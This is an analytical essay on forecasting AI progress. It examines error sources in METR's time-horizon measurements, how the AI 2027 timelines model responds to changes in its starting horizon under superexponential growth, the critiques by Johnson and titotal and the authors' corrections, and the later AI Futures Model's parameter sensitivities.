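Nobody could make a millionfold error in measuring the horizon on software tasks without noticing. AI would struggle with anything that takes a person more than a seventh of a second if the true horizon were a million times shorter than a working week, and could complete tasks that take a person 20,000 years if it were a million times longer. An error that large could come only from applying the software horizon to very different work, or from misjudging the horizon needed for a milestone such as fully automating coding.

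### Errors that move the whole line

The known measurement errors are much smaller than tenfold. In a January 2026 note from METR, one of the paper's main authors wrote that the error bars had usually been about a factor of two in each direction. They have widened as models have approached the limit of the test. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

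The intervals are wide because METR had only about 230 tasks at the time, none longer than 30 hours. In May 2026 it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. The next month METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities, though the results were roughly on trend.

The estimates also depend on the analysis. METR's March note describes a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent horizons by up to a quarter. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Leaving out the public tasks cuts Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, mostly because the model did very well on a handful of them.

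The task lengths are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are probably there partly because someone overestimated their length, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this and also excluding the public tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes. The difference is a little over one doubling, or about five months of progress.

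The choice of whom to time makes a larger difference. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to fix problems in METR's own software. METR's horizons are therefore based on how long tasks take a newcomer, and they would be much shorter if based on an experienced employee's times.

"80% success" is also ambiguous, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an AI succeeds 95% of the time at easy ten-minute tasks, 80% at average ones and 20% at hard ones. If the three kinds are equally common, its success rate on a random ten-minute task is 65%. Its 80% horizon is therefore ten minutes if measured on tasks of average difficulty (the "typical" definition), but shorter if measured on random tasks (the "marginal" definition).

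*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis, found that marginal horizons were roughly ten times shorter than typical ones. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the marginal horizon was 0.8 minutes and the typical one was 21, while METR had reported about 15. METR staff replied that their method was closer to the marginal definition, since they fit each curve to easy and hard tasks alike. One of them had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that errors in the estimated task lengths had been treated as real differences in difficulty in the reanalysis. Its author withdrew the claim that METR used the typical definition but thought METR's method matched neither definition.

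Even this dispute has a limited effect on dates. If growth is exponential, the reanalysis predicts a one-month horizon at 80% success in February 2029 under the typical definition and 20 months later, in October 2030, under the marginal one.

| Source of error | Size | Shift at a seven-month doubling time | Shift at a four-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out public tasks (Opus 4.6) | 1.7 times | 5 months | 3 months |
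| Usual error bars | 2 times | 7 months | 4 months |
| Upper error bar for Opus 4.6 | 5.5 times | 17 months | 10 months |
| Contractors or maintainers | 5–18 times | 16–29 months | 9–17 months |
| Typical or marginal 80% success | About 10 times | 23 months | 13 months |
| Software or visual computer use | 40–100 times | 37–47 months | 21–27 months |

The last row comes from METR's January note, which reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which an AI must operate a computer by looking at the screen. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

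### Errors that tilt the line

An error cancels out of the growth rate only if it changes the time horizons of old and new models by the same factor. If METR overestimates the length of long tasks by a larger factor than that of short ones, it inflates newer models' horizons more and overestimates the growth rate.

The January note argues that this hardly affects the overall trend, because the tasks' lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings. Overestimating the longest tasks threefold would remove only 1.6 of those doublings and lengthen the doubling time from seven months to eight. For the same reason, it makes little difference whether GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, had a horizon of half a second or three seconds.

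The same error matters far more over a short period. Measured horizons grew sixfold in the nine months after the first paper, doubling every three and a half months. If the later measurements were three times too high, true growth was only twofold and the doubling time was nine months, so growth had not accelerated. Tom Cunningham of METR raised this possibility because most of the longer tasks had no measured human completion times. One of his colleagues recalled that only about five of the 30 longest tasks had them.

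The latest figures make that explanation less likely. Between March 2025 and November 2026, the longest horizon rose from 50 minutes to about 40 hours, or 48-fold. If the newest reading is three times too high, the true increase is still 16-fold. That is four doublings in 20 months, or one every five months, which is clearly faster than one every seven.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested the effect of uncertain human times more systematically. Systematic errors as large as the usual differences between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. The check did not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers. If it did, the recorded lengths of those tasks are too short, and AI has been improving faster than the chart shows.

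The time a task takes humans may also be an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks of two minutes, whereas difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Raising a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of four minutes, so some of the growth from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet was probably easier than it looked. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

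Past data also don't settle the future shape of the curve. In the reanalysis, exponential growth and a curve that bends upward fitted the results about equally well. The exponential reached a one-month horizon in September 2028, only ten months after the upward-bending curve did in November 2027. For a 125-year horizon, the gap was two and a half years. One of METR's researchers objected that the reanalysis used only recent models and that an exponential fits the record since 2019 better than most of the alternatives. The author added the older data, and the fits were still close. Some forecasts of full coding automation rely on the curve bending upward.

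Actual changes in the growth rate have already made forecasts too low. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 40 hours as her 80th percentile. The old trend implied less than 20 hours. By November the horizon was about 40 hours. At the current pace it will reach one month around the middle of 2027, while METR's original trend implied 2030.

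The rate may be changing again. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a November 2026 estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI.) A given number of doublings would take more than twice as long at the low end of that interval as at the high end.

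### Test tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and most have answers that a computer can check, while most jobs depend on context and judgement. If AI is worse at real work by a constant factor, that also shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope. Kwa and colleagues found some support for this. The models they tested did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those in a changing environment, but progress on these tasks was about as fast as on less messy ones.

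Newer evidence suggests the gap may be growing. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon had grown much more slowly since June than the extrapolation predicted.

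The extrapolated horizons come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, not from METR's own measurements. Critics questioned whether the index is a suitable basis, and some also said the companies' data might include impossible tasks. If more than a fifth of the tasks were impossible, no AI could reach 80% success at any length. But the size of the gap matters less than whether it is growing. Going from 12 minutes to one month takes just over three years if the horizon on real work doubles every four months, and six and a half years if it doubles every eight.

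Task length may be the wrong measure for some work. OpenAI found no correlation between its models' success at freelance software jobs and the jobs' prices, which are a rough guide to the hours they take. METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new tests of AI abilities, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. If success at such work depends on something other than length, even an accurately measured trend in time horizons cannot predict when that work will be automated.

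## The AI 2027 timelines model: a millionfold change in the starting point

Turning METR's chart into a forecast requires assumptions about how the curve continues and how far it has to go. The most widely read attempt, *AI 2027*, appeared in April 2025, a month after METR's first results. This scenario by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, describes an AI company that automates its own programming in early 2027 and builds superintelligent AI within about a year. The group published a timelines model with it to explain why such an early date was plausible. Within weeks, a reader showed that changing the model's main evidence, the length of task AI can do today, by a factor of a million could leave its forecast almost unchanged.

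### How the model reaches a date

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. This is an AI that can do any coding task a leading AI company's best engineer can, 30 times as fast. It must also need little enough computing power that the company could run 30 copies per human engineer on 5% of its total. The simpler of the paper's two methods extends the trend in 80% time horizons. The table gives the main inputs, with 80% intervals in brackets. Task lengths are in working time, so a year is 2,000 hours.

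| Input | Eli Lifland | Nikola Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| Doubling time in March 2025 | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Chance that doublings get faster | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that they stay the same | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that they get slower | 10% | 10% |
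| Speed-up of algorithmic progress once a superhuman coder exists | 8.5 times (2.5 to 40) | 5.5 times (2 to 20) |

Lifland thought an AI would need a horizon of about six months on real work. He raised this to ten years on METR's scale because METR's tasks are tidier than real projects and METR timed people who were new to the code.

Growth is superexponential when each doubling takes less time than the one before, and in the model's superexponential runs each takes 10% less. The simulation draws a value for each uncertain input, calculates how long the horizon takes to reach the required length, and adds about four months to make the AI fast and cheap enough. It then subtracts about one month because companies' internal models are better than the ones they release.

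The simulation then shortens the wait to account for AI helping with AI research. At the start, algorithmic progress is about 1.1 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. In Lifland's median case, this multiplier rises to 8.5 by the time the superhuman coder arrives. It applies to only half of AI progress, since the other half comes from more computing power. With this speed-up, even the runs labelled "exponential" grow faster than exponentially in calendar time.

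Lifland's median date for the superhuman coder was August 2027 under the first method, with an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039. He trusted the second method more, which starts from a benchmark of AI research tasks and gave a median of December 2028. After allowing for factors outside both models, he put his overall median at 2030.

### Johnson's test

Peter Johnson, a reader who had gone through the code, took only the superexponential runs and varied the starting horizon from 15 milliseconds to 4 hours, a factor of 960,000. The horizon is the length of the tasks an AI can already do, measured by how long they take a person. The forecast date for a superhuman coder hardly changed.

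Lifland at first disagreed that the model was insensitive. Johnson had also plotted all the runs together, and their medians ranged from 2027 to 2035, which Lifland considered very different results. The most likely year was 2027 or 2028 in every case. Lifland thought this was reasonable too, because he expected growth in investment and research staff to slow around 2029.

Both descriptions were accurate. Superexponential runs made up only 45% of Lifland's total, so the overall median fell among the remaining runs, which took many more years when the starting horizon was very low. The median could therefore reach 2035 even though the superexponential runs changed little.

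Another commenter asked whether it made sense to give a superhuman coder a 10% chance of arriving within a year if AI's horizon were only 15 nanoseconds. Lifland then changed his mind and agreed that there was "some unreasonable behavior" when the horizon starts very low. He said he would have considered strong superexponential growth much less likely from such a starting point. His probabilities were meant for an AI with a 15-minute horizon, but the code applied them to any horizon.

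### Why the starting point dropped out

Let the first doubling take T months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, n doublings take

S = T + 0.9T + 0.9²T + … + 0.9^(n−1)T

Multiplying both sides by 0.9 and subtracting the result from the original removes every term except the first and the last:

S − 0.9S = T − 0.9^n × T

S = T × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 10T. With T at four months, ten doublings take 26 months and 30 doublings take 38. The extra 20 doublings, a millionfold increase in the horizon, add only 12 months, compared with 80 under plain exponential growth.

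The limit is ten times the first doubling time, not ten doublings. In this example, the horizon grows about a thousandfold in the first 26 months and then becomes infinite in the next 14. Solving for n gives the horizon after t months, where H is the starting horizon:

horizon = H × (1 − 0.1t / T)^(−6.6)

At t = 10T the bracket is zero, and because it is raised to a negative power, the formula gives infinity whatever the value of H. After that date it no longer gives a real number.

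The next table shows how long AI takes to reach Lifland's ten-year requirement from various starting horizons. The first doubling takes four months in every case, and there are no speed-ups from AI research.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Each takes 10% less time | All take the same time | Each takes 10% more time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 12.3 | 2.4 years | 4.1 years | 7.4 years |
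| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 2.7 years | 5.4 years | 12 years |
| 15 milliseconds | 32.2 | 3.2 years | 10.7 years | 68 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 3.3 years | 17.4 years | 474 years |

Changing the starting point from 4 hours to 15 milliseconds moves the superexponential forecast by less than ten months. With Lifland's median settings, the speed-ups cut the wait roughly in half, which reduces the difference to about five months. T varies randomly by much more than that, which is why Johnson's distributions looked almost identical.

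### Stable for the wrong reason

METR's robustness claim was a real result, because the measured growth rate determines how far an error moves the dates. In the AI 2027 model's superexponential runs, the date did not move despite a millionfold change in the starting horizon, because the formula had fixed the date before taking the evidence into account. This makes the forecast look extremely robust, but the measured horizon could not support it because the result was insensitive to that measurement.

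This insensitivity does not follow from the hypothesis behind superexponential growth, which is that doublings get easier as tasks get longer. Under that hypothesis, the doubling time should depend on the horizon AI has reached. The code gave the same first doubling time to an AI that starts at 15 milliseconds and one that starts at 15 minutes, though the first should take longer to double.

The authors later accepted this and recommended shifting the whole curve to a later date when the starting horizon is lower. If the doubling time is four months at a horizon of 15 minutes, it should be about 21 months at 15 milliseconds. Lowering the start from 4 hours to 15 milliseconds then delays the forecast by almost 16 years, compared with less than seven under exponential growth. With the curve shifted this way, a superexponential forecast is more sensitive to the starting point than an exponential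 one.

The fault also affects how the model responds to errors of a realistic size. Suppose METR's horizons were ten times too long, which is about the gap between the disputed definitions of 80% success. The original superexponential runs would move by only two months, the shifted curve by 17 months, and the exponential curve by 13 months.

The model's insensitivity to the required horizon is easier to defend. Lifland's 80% interval for it runs from one month to 1,200 years, a factor of more than 14,000, but moving from one end to the other changes the superexponential date by only about 11 months. If horizons shoot up towards infinity, AI will pass all of these lengths in quick succession, so it matters little which one a superhuman coder needs. This argument depends on the superexponential hypothesis being correct.

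The date depended heavily on numbers that had received much less attention. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, instead of 10%, the wait from a 15-minute horizon would rise from 33 months to 45. At 15%, it would fall to 25. This threefold range moves the date by twice as much as the millionfold change in the starting horizon. Lifland and Jurkovic gave no range for the 10%. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalled that they chose 10% because it seemed "roughly reasonable". When he added a range in May 2025, the median moved by only one month. That is a weak test because variation on either side of 10% largely cancels out in the median, and it does not show what would happen if 10% were the wrong centre.

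Mistakes in the speed-ups also affected the forecast. Halfway to the superhuman coder, AI was supposed to multiply the pace of algorithmic progress by 1.87, but a coding error made the multiplier 3.06. Correcting this error alone moved the median by about nine months.

The model also left out diminishing returns. In it, doubling researchers' speed doubled the pace of progress, although discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. As an extreme example, Lifland said on AXRP that if algorithms were already close to their physical limits, progress would be very slow even with an AI that made research a million times faster. Allowing for diminishing returns added 13 months to the median, more than twice the effect of Johnson's millionfold change on the superexponential runs.

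### titotal's critique

In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, published a much longer critique, which showed that the superexponential curve becomes infinite on a date that doesn't depend on the starting horizon or the required one. Even if AI's horizon started at a nanosecond and had to reach a trillion years, the curve would get there before the end of 2029.

titotal also showed how little past data constrained the choice of curve. A different superexponential curve, also with three adjustable numbers, fitted METR's results about as well. It gave a horizon of a few months in 2030, when the fitted version of the authors' curve was already infinite. titotal drew six curves in all, each with a plausible excuse for the data it missed, and they put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. Since METR had only 11 data points, titotal thought that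 a model with six or more adjustable numbers could be made to give almost any answer.

Running the simulation backwards exposed the coding error. The backward run implied that in 2022, AI assistance had multiplied the pace of algorithmic progress by about 0.6, which would mean it had slowed researchers down. Jurkovic estimated that the AI tools of 2022 to 2024 had made progress 3% to 30% faster.

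The second method also left evidence unused. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and projected that AI would match the best humans sometime in 2026. But the simulation did not use that date. Instead, each forecaster entered a date range by hand, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

Lifland and Jurkovic had also reported that the highest score AI could ever reach on RE-Bench made little difference, because changing it by 0.25 moved the date by only about half a year. They had tried ceilings around 2.0, and the target was 1.5. titotal noted that with a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach the target. Lifland and Jurkovic had good reason to expect a higher ceiling, since human solutions already scored well and METR's estimates of the maximum were higher still. But they tested only ceilings above the target, so they could not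 have found the point at which the conclusion changes.

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepted several of these points, including the coding error and the poor fit between the parts of the second method. The group paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. The corrections and a few smaller improvements moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder in the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

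The group considered this a normal revision that did not change its main claim that 2027 was a serious possibility. A 30% chance is enough to justify preparing, but that estimate still depended on giving substantial weight to superexponential growth, the part of the model that titotal found least justified.

### The case for superexponential growth

AI 2027 gives two arguments for superexponential growth in the time horizon. The first is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, since a horizon measures only which human tasks an AI can do. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible with a finite amount of effective compute, growth must become superexponential at some point.

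Lifland and Jurkovic had themselves noted a gap in this argument in April. METR grades AI on whether it completes a task, not on whether it does better than a person would, so even a superhuman AI has a finite horizon if its success rate keeps falling as tasks get longer. Even if the argument is sound, it does not show when growth would noticeably depart from exponential, which could be long after AI has automated coding.

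The other argument is that doubling the length of a task should require fewer new skills as tasks get longer. An AI may have to learn many facts and techniques to get from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks. But projects lasting 1,000 years and 2,000 years both depend on planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes, so an AI that can manage the shorter one should need to learn little more to manage the longer one. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz found this convincing. He argued that the main obstacle to longer tasks is that errors build up, and that an AI able to recover from its errors has mostly overcome this obstacle.

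titotal doubted that this applies to current AI, which learns from examples, because tutorials for short tasks are far more common than records of year-long projects. In a later exchange, titotal calculated that at the extreme end of the curve, AI would go from 1,000-year tasks to 10,000-year tasks in about five weeks. Neither computing power nor training data would change much in that time, and the model counts the help that AI gives to research separately. It is hard to see what would cause such a jump.

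The AI 2027 timelines forecast cited the faster doubling of time horizons since 2024 as a sign of superexponential growth. Johnson objected that the model already assumed AI was speeding up research, which could explain the same acceleration. Using that acceleration to justify a further source of growth would count the evidence twice. Lifland replied that the two effects are distinct and that a good model should include both. Although they are distinct, a single acceleration in the data cannot show that both are present.

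In May 2025 Lifland made the chance of superexponential growth rise with the horizon. Only a quarter of runs now started out superexponential, and most of the others became superexponential later. This change is closer to the argument about skills, and it moved the median by five months. It did not fully fix the problem Johnson had found, because the schedule of probabilities began at the current horizon, and anyone who lowered the starting horizon still had to extend the schedule by hand.

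Lifland has since become more confident that growth is superexponential, giving it a probability of 90% by August 2026. He said on AXRP that setting the curve's exact shape was one of the biggest limitations of the approach. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the past equally well with a curve that becomes infinite in 2045. Lifland agreed that this was an unavoidable problem until forecasters settle on a trend and how to extend it.

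### Whether to publish an imperfect model

titotal objected most strongly to people making life decisions on the basis of the forecast. Physicists, titotal wrote, expect a model to have either a strong theoretical justification or a record of matching data before anyone relies on it, and this one had neither. titotal declined to offer a rival forecast and recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty.

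AI Futures Project answered that everyone has to rely on some forecast. Someone deciding whether to go to law school pays a large cost now for benefits spread over decades, and ignoring AI in that decision means assuming that it will not transform the profession soon. AI Futures Project argued that a flawed model combined with judgement is better than judgement alone, and that publishing the model lets others find its flaws. People can also check a model's predictions about the next year or two. Mowshowitz added that most other claims about the future of AI would fail much faster under the same scrutiny.

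Johnson and titotal could identify the errors only because the model's authors had released their code, and the authors corrected many of those errors. Johnson did not object to publishing such models, but he wanted the authors to begin with the assumptions that determined the result and to publish tests like his. Lifland replied that more testing would have taken much longer and probably led to similar conclusions about 2027. Even if the conclusions had been similar, the tests would have shown readers how little of the forecast came from METR's data.

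One commenter argued that if experienced forecasters choose a curve and its settings because the result feels right, readers learn what those forecasters believe, whereas a trend with independent support that pointed to 2027 would be evidence about AI. The forecasters' beliefs may deserve weight, but the simulation adds little to them. In December 2025 the authors added a note to the forecast that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". The same month they replaced the model with one that, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put full coding automation about three to five years later, partly because it assumes smaller speed-ups along the way.

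### The forecast against the record

By late 2026, one version of the original forecast had proved much too fast. That version, plotted by titotal, used the superexponential curve with Jurkovic's median settings and the original speed-ups. On that curve, the 80% horizon passed 1.5 months in mid-2026 and ten years by the end of the year. In November 2026, the longest actual 50% horizon was about 40 hours, and 80% horizons are shorter.

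Without the speed-ups, the same superexponential curve, starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months in March 2025, implies 48-fold growth in 20 months, which is what METR measured for 50% horizons. But exponential growth with a constant doubling time of 3.6 months fits equally well, so the match is no evidence that growth is superexponential. 80% horizons will reach Lifland's ten-year requirement in April 2028 if they follow the superexponential curve, or in early 2030 if they follow the exponential one.

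## The AI Futures Model: the shape of the growth curve

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the AI 2027 timelines model with the AI Futures Model. The new model still uses METR's time horizons as its main evidence and still assumes that each doubling of the horizon comes more easily than the last, but almost everything else changed. It has 33 parameters and simulates the research that improves AI. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff while using no more than 5% of the company's computing power. Changing a single parameter can still move the date of that milestone by two decades.

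### From research to a date

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* projects the growth of computing power and research staff separately, then feeds both into the model to calculate the growth of effective compute. It explains that software efficiency grows through research, as Thomas Kwa of METR also summarised in the comments.

In the model, research begins with coding labour. As effective compute grows, the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so the ones AI cannot yet do limit how much the others contribute. Adding coders who work in parallel also brings diminishing returns. With the default settings, four times as much coding labour gives only about twice the speed.

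Experiments need computing power as well as code. In the model, more of either helps less and less if the other stays fixed. Multiplying the output of experiments by research taste, which is skill at choosing and interpreting them, gives research effort. Software efficiency S then grows at

growth rate of S = research effort / S^β

where β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and software becomes 100 times as efficient, the same research effort produces a tenth of the growth rate.

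The model uses time horizons only to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. It works out how much effective compute has grown with each doubling of the horizon, then extends that relationship to the horizon an Automated Coder would require. Lifland set that horizon at 125 years and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo at three years. The authors noted that biological anchors could be used to estimate the effective compute instead.

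The shape of the horizon curve therefore determines a level parameter, and a small change in shape can change that parameter enormously. Suppose the horizon starts at half an hour and at first doubles every 5.5 months, while effective compute grows 13-fold a year. The table shows how many orders of magnitude effective compute must grow by to reach each requirement. A factor of 0.90 means each doubling takes 10% fewer orders of magnitude than the one before.

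| Factor | Three-year horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| 0.95 | 5.1 | 6.3 |
| 0.99 | 6.5 | 8.8 |
| 1.00 (exponential) | 6.9 | 9.7 |

One required horizon is about 40 times as long as the other. At a factor of 0.90, choosing the longer one only about triples the effective compute needed. Raising the factor from 0.90 to 0.99 multiplies the compute needed for the 125-year horizon by more than 25,000.

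### Where the five-year delay came from

With every input at its median, the superexponential version of the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new model predicted one in December 2031. The new model's developers broke down the difference roughly as follows.

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it fully automates coding | 2 years |
| Software progress also depends on computing power for experiments | 1 year |
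| Computing power and research staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| New estimates of other inputs, mostly for the time horizon | 1 year |

The first two rows account for three of the five years and are changes to the equations. These include adding the diminishing returns that the old model left out and assuming a less optimistic path for AI's help with research. The third row is a new projection. Only 0.6 years came from 80% time horizons growing more slowly than the old settings implied.

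The old model's 80% interval extended to 2039, so it included the new date. But none of its runs represented a shortage of computing power for experiments, so the interval was wide for other reasons.

### What moves the date most

In December 2025, the model's median date for an Automated Coder was late 2030 with Lifland's settings and 2029 with Kokotajlo's. In his notes on the published sensitivity analysis, Kwa describes the date as very sensitive to how superexponential the growth is, and also to the present doubling time and the required horizon. He wrote in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that changing how superexponential the growth is could by itself move the date from 2028 to 2049.

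One of the model's authors made a direct comparison in the comments while checking whether these inputs affect how fast AI improves after coding is automated. The author tried several ways to delay the Automated Coder to about 2040.

| Change to the default settings | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| Factor raised to 0.99 | January 2040 |
| Present doubling time raised to 9.5 months | December 2039 |
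| Required horizon raised to its maximum | Earlier than 2040 |
| Maximum required horizon and a factor of 0.95 | July 2038 |
| The same, with a doubling time of 6 months | August 2040 |

A factor of 0.99 delayed the date more than even the largest required horizon that the website allowed. Raising the doubling time to 9.5 months had nearly the same effect, although that is only 1.7 times the authors' median of 5.5 months.

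The simple arithmetic behind the earlier table would put the 0.99 case around the end of 2033, because 8.8 orders of magnitude take eight years at 13-fold a year. The model's date is six years later, probably because computing power and research staff grow more slowly in it during the 2030s. A requirement takes far longer to meet if it falls just beyond the period of fast growth than if it falls within it.

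Kokotajlo tried a purely exponential curve with his own settings and got 2034, five years later than his default. When he also shortened the doubling time to the four months seen since 2024, the exponential curve gave 2030. A faster present trend could therefore offset four of the five years added by removing superexponential growth. He doubted the faster trend would last, because companies had begun expanding reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) in 2024 and could not keep expanding it at the same pace. But the models released over the next few months stayed on the faster trend.

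In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo cut his doubling time to four months and lowered his required horizon from three years to one. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland cut his doubling time by less than a fifth, to four and a half months, and his median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

### A model without time horizons

Kwa thought that the horizon was too poorly defined at the lengths that matter. It is unclear, for example, whether a three-year horizon means that an AI could do a three-year project with ordinary feedback from a manager or with less. He built an eight-parameter version that leaves out horizons and links effective compute directly to the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. It assumes that this share never reaches 100% and that growth is not inherently superexponential. Its median date for 99% automation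 was still 2032.

The main unknown in this version is how steeply automation rises with effective compute. Kwa estimates that going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. Starting from 37.5%, the middle of his range for January 2026, reaching 99% would then take between 2,000 and two billion times as much. Kwa had software efficiency growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, or 13-fold together. At that rate, the million-fold difference between those two requirements amounts to a little over five years of growth.

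In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, the date passed 2036 only towards the slow end of that range, and strongly diminishing returns alone delayed it to just 2034. He concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or people deliberately slowed it. He was less sure of the exact year. He had spent about 15 hours on the model and called its inputs "basically educated guesses".

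Kwa's version also avoids an awkward feature of the AI Futures Model, in which the share of coding tasks that AI can do approaches a ceiling of 105%. A share above 100% has no literal meaning, but the higher ceiling ensures that AI eventually does every task. With a ceiling of 100%, people would always be better at some important coding tasks, and an AI that strictly replaced the whole staff would never arrive. Kwa found the 105% "somewhat arbitrary". Research output in his model still rises 300-fold to 3,000-fold by 2035 without full automation, so the exact ceiling matters much more for when AI could replace the whole staff, if ever, than for the speed of research.

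### Three ways to estimate the requirement

By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had accepted much of this criticism. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) conceded that nobody knew which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. It added two other ways to estimate the effective compute an Automated Coder needs.

Their favourite uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. In its simplest form, the wait is

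t = log2((U_AC − 1) / (U − 1)) × doubling time

where U is the present uplift and U_AC is the uplift at which AI could replace the engineers. Kokotajlo put these at 2 and 20, with a doubling time of five months. That makes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028.

The distance is so short that errors in levels matter about as much as errors in growth. A doubling time of ten months would move the date to early 2030, and raising the required uplift from 20 to 200 would move it to late 2029. The date is especially sensitive to the present uplift because the calculation subtracts 1 from it. Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04 is about half his estimate of 2, but subtracting 1 leaves 0.04 instead of 1, which is 25 times smaller and moves the date by nearly two years.

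The third method uses the revenue of the leading AI developer. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The authors guessed how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. They assumed revenue growth of five to seven times a year, below Anthropic's recent tenfold growth, because they expected a slowdown.

One reader questioned whether a speed-up shows that AI can work alone. An AI could multiply human output by any factor and still produce nothing without humans. The full model deals with this only by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every task.

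### What agreement between the methods is worth

All three methods gave similar dates, which surprised the authors and made them somewhat more confident. Kokotajlo said he had guessed the inputs without working out the results in his head. He also got a similar answer from a fourth method, based on events having moved at about 75% of the pace of the AI 2027 scenario, which implied an Automated Coder in mid-2027.

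Agreement between the methods is evidence because unrelated errors rarely coincide. If three dates were drawn independently and at random from an eight-year period, they would all fall within a year of one another only about 4% of the time. The evidence is weaker the more inputs the methods share, because an error in a shared input moves all the dates together.

Each of the three methods only sets the effective compute requirement, or helps to calibrate it, and the same model then turns that requirement into a date, so an error in projected computing power or in the returns to research would affect all three. Some of the evidence also comes from the same company, since surveys of Anthropic's staff informed the estimates of uplift and Anthropic's sales informed those of revenue. AI Futures Project acknowledged that its forecasters might have chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views.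 Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's results before settling on his inputs for that method.

The forecasts varied more between forecasters than between methods. After personal adjustments, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029, and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland's 90th percentile was 2070.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

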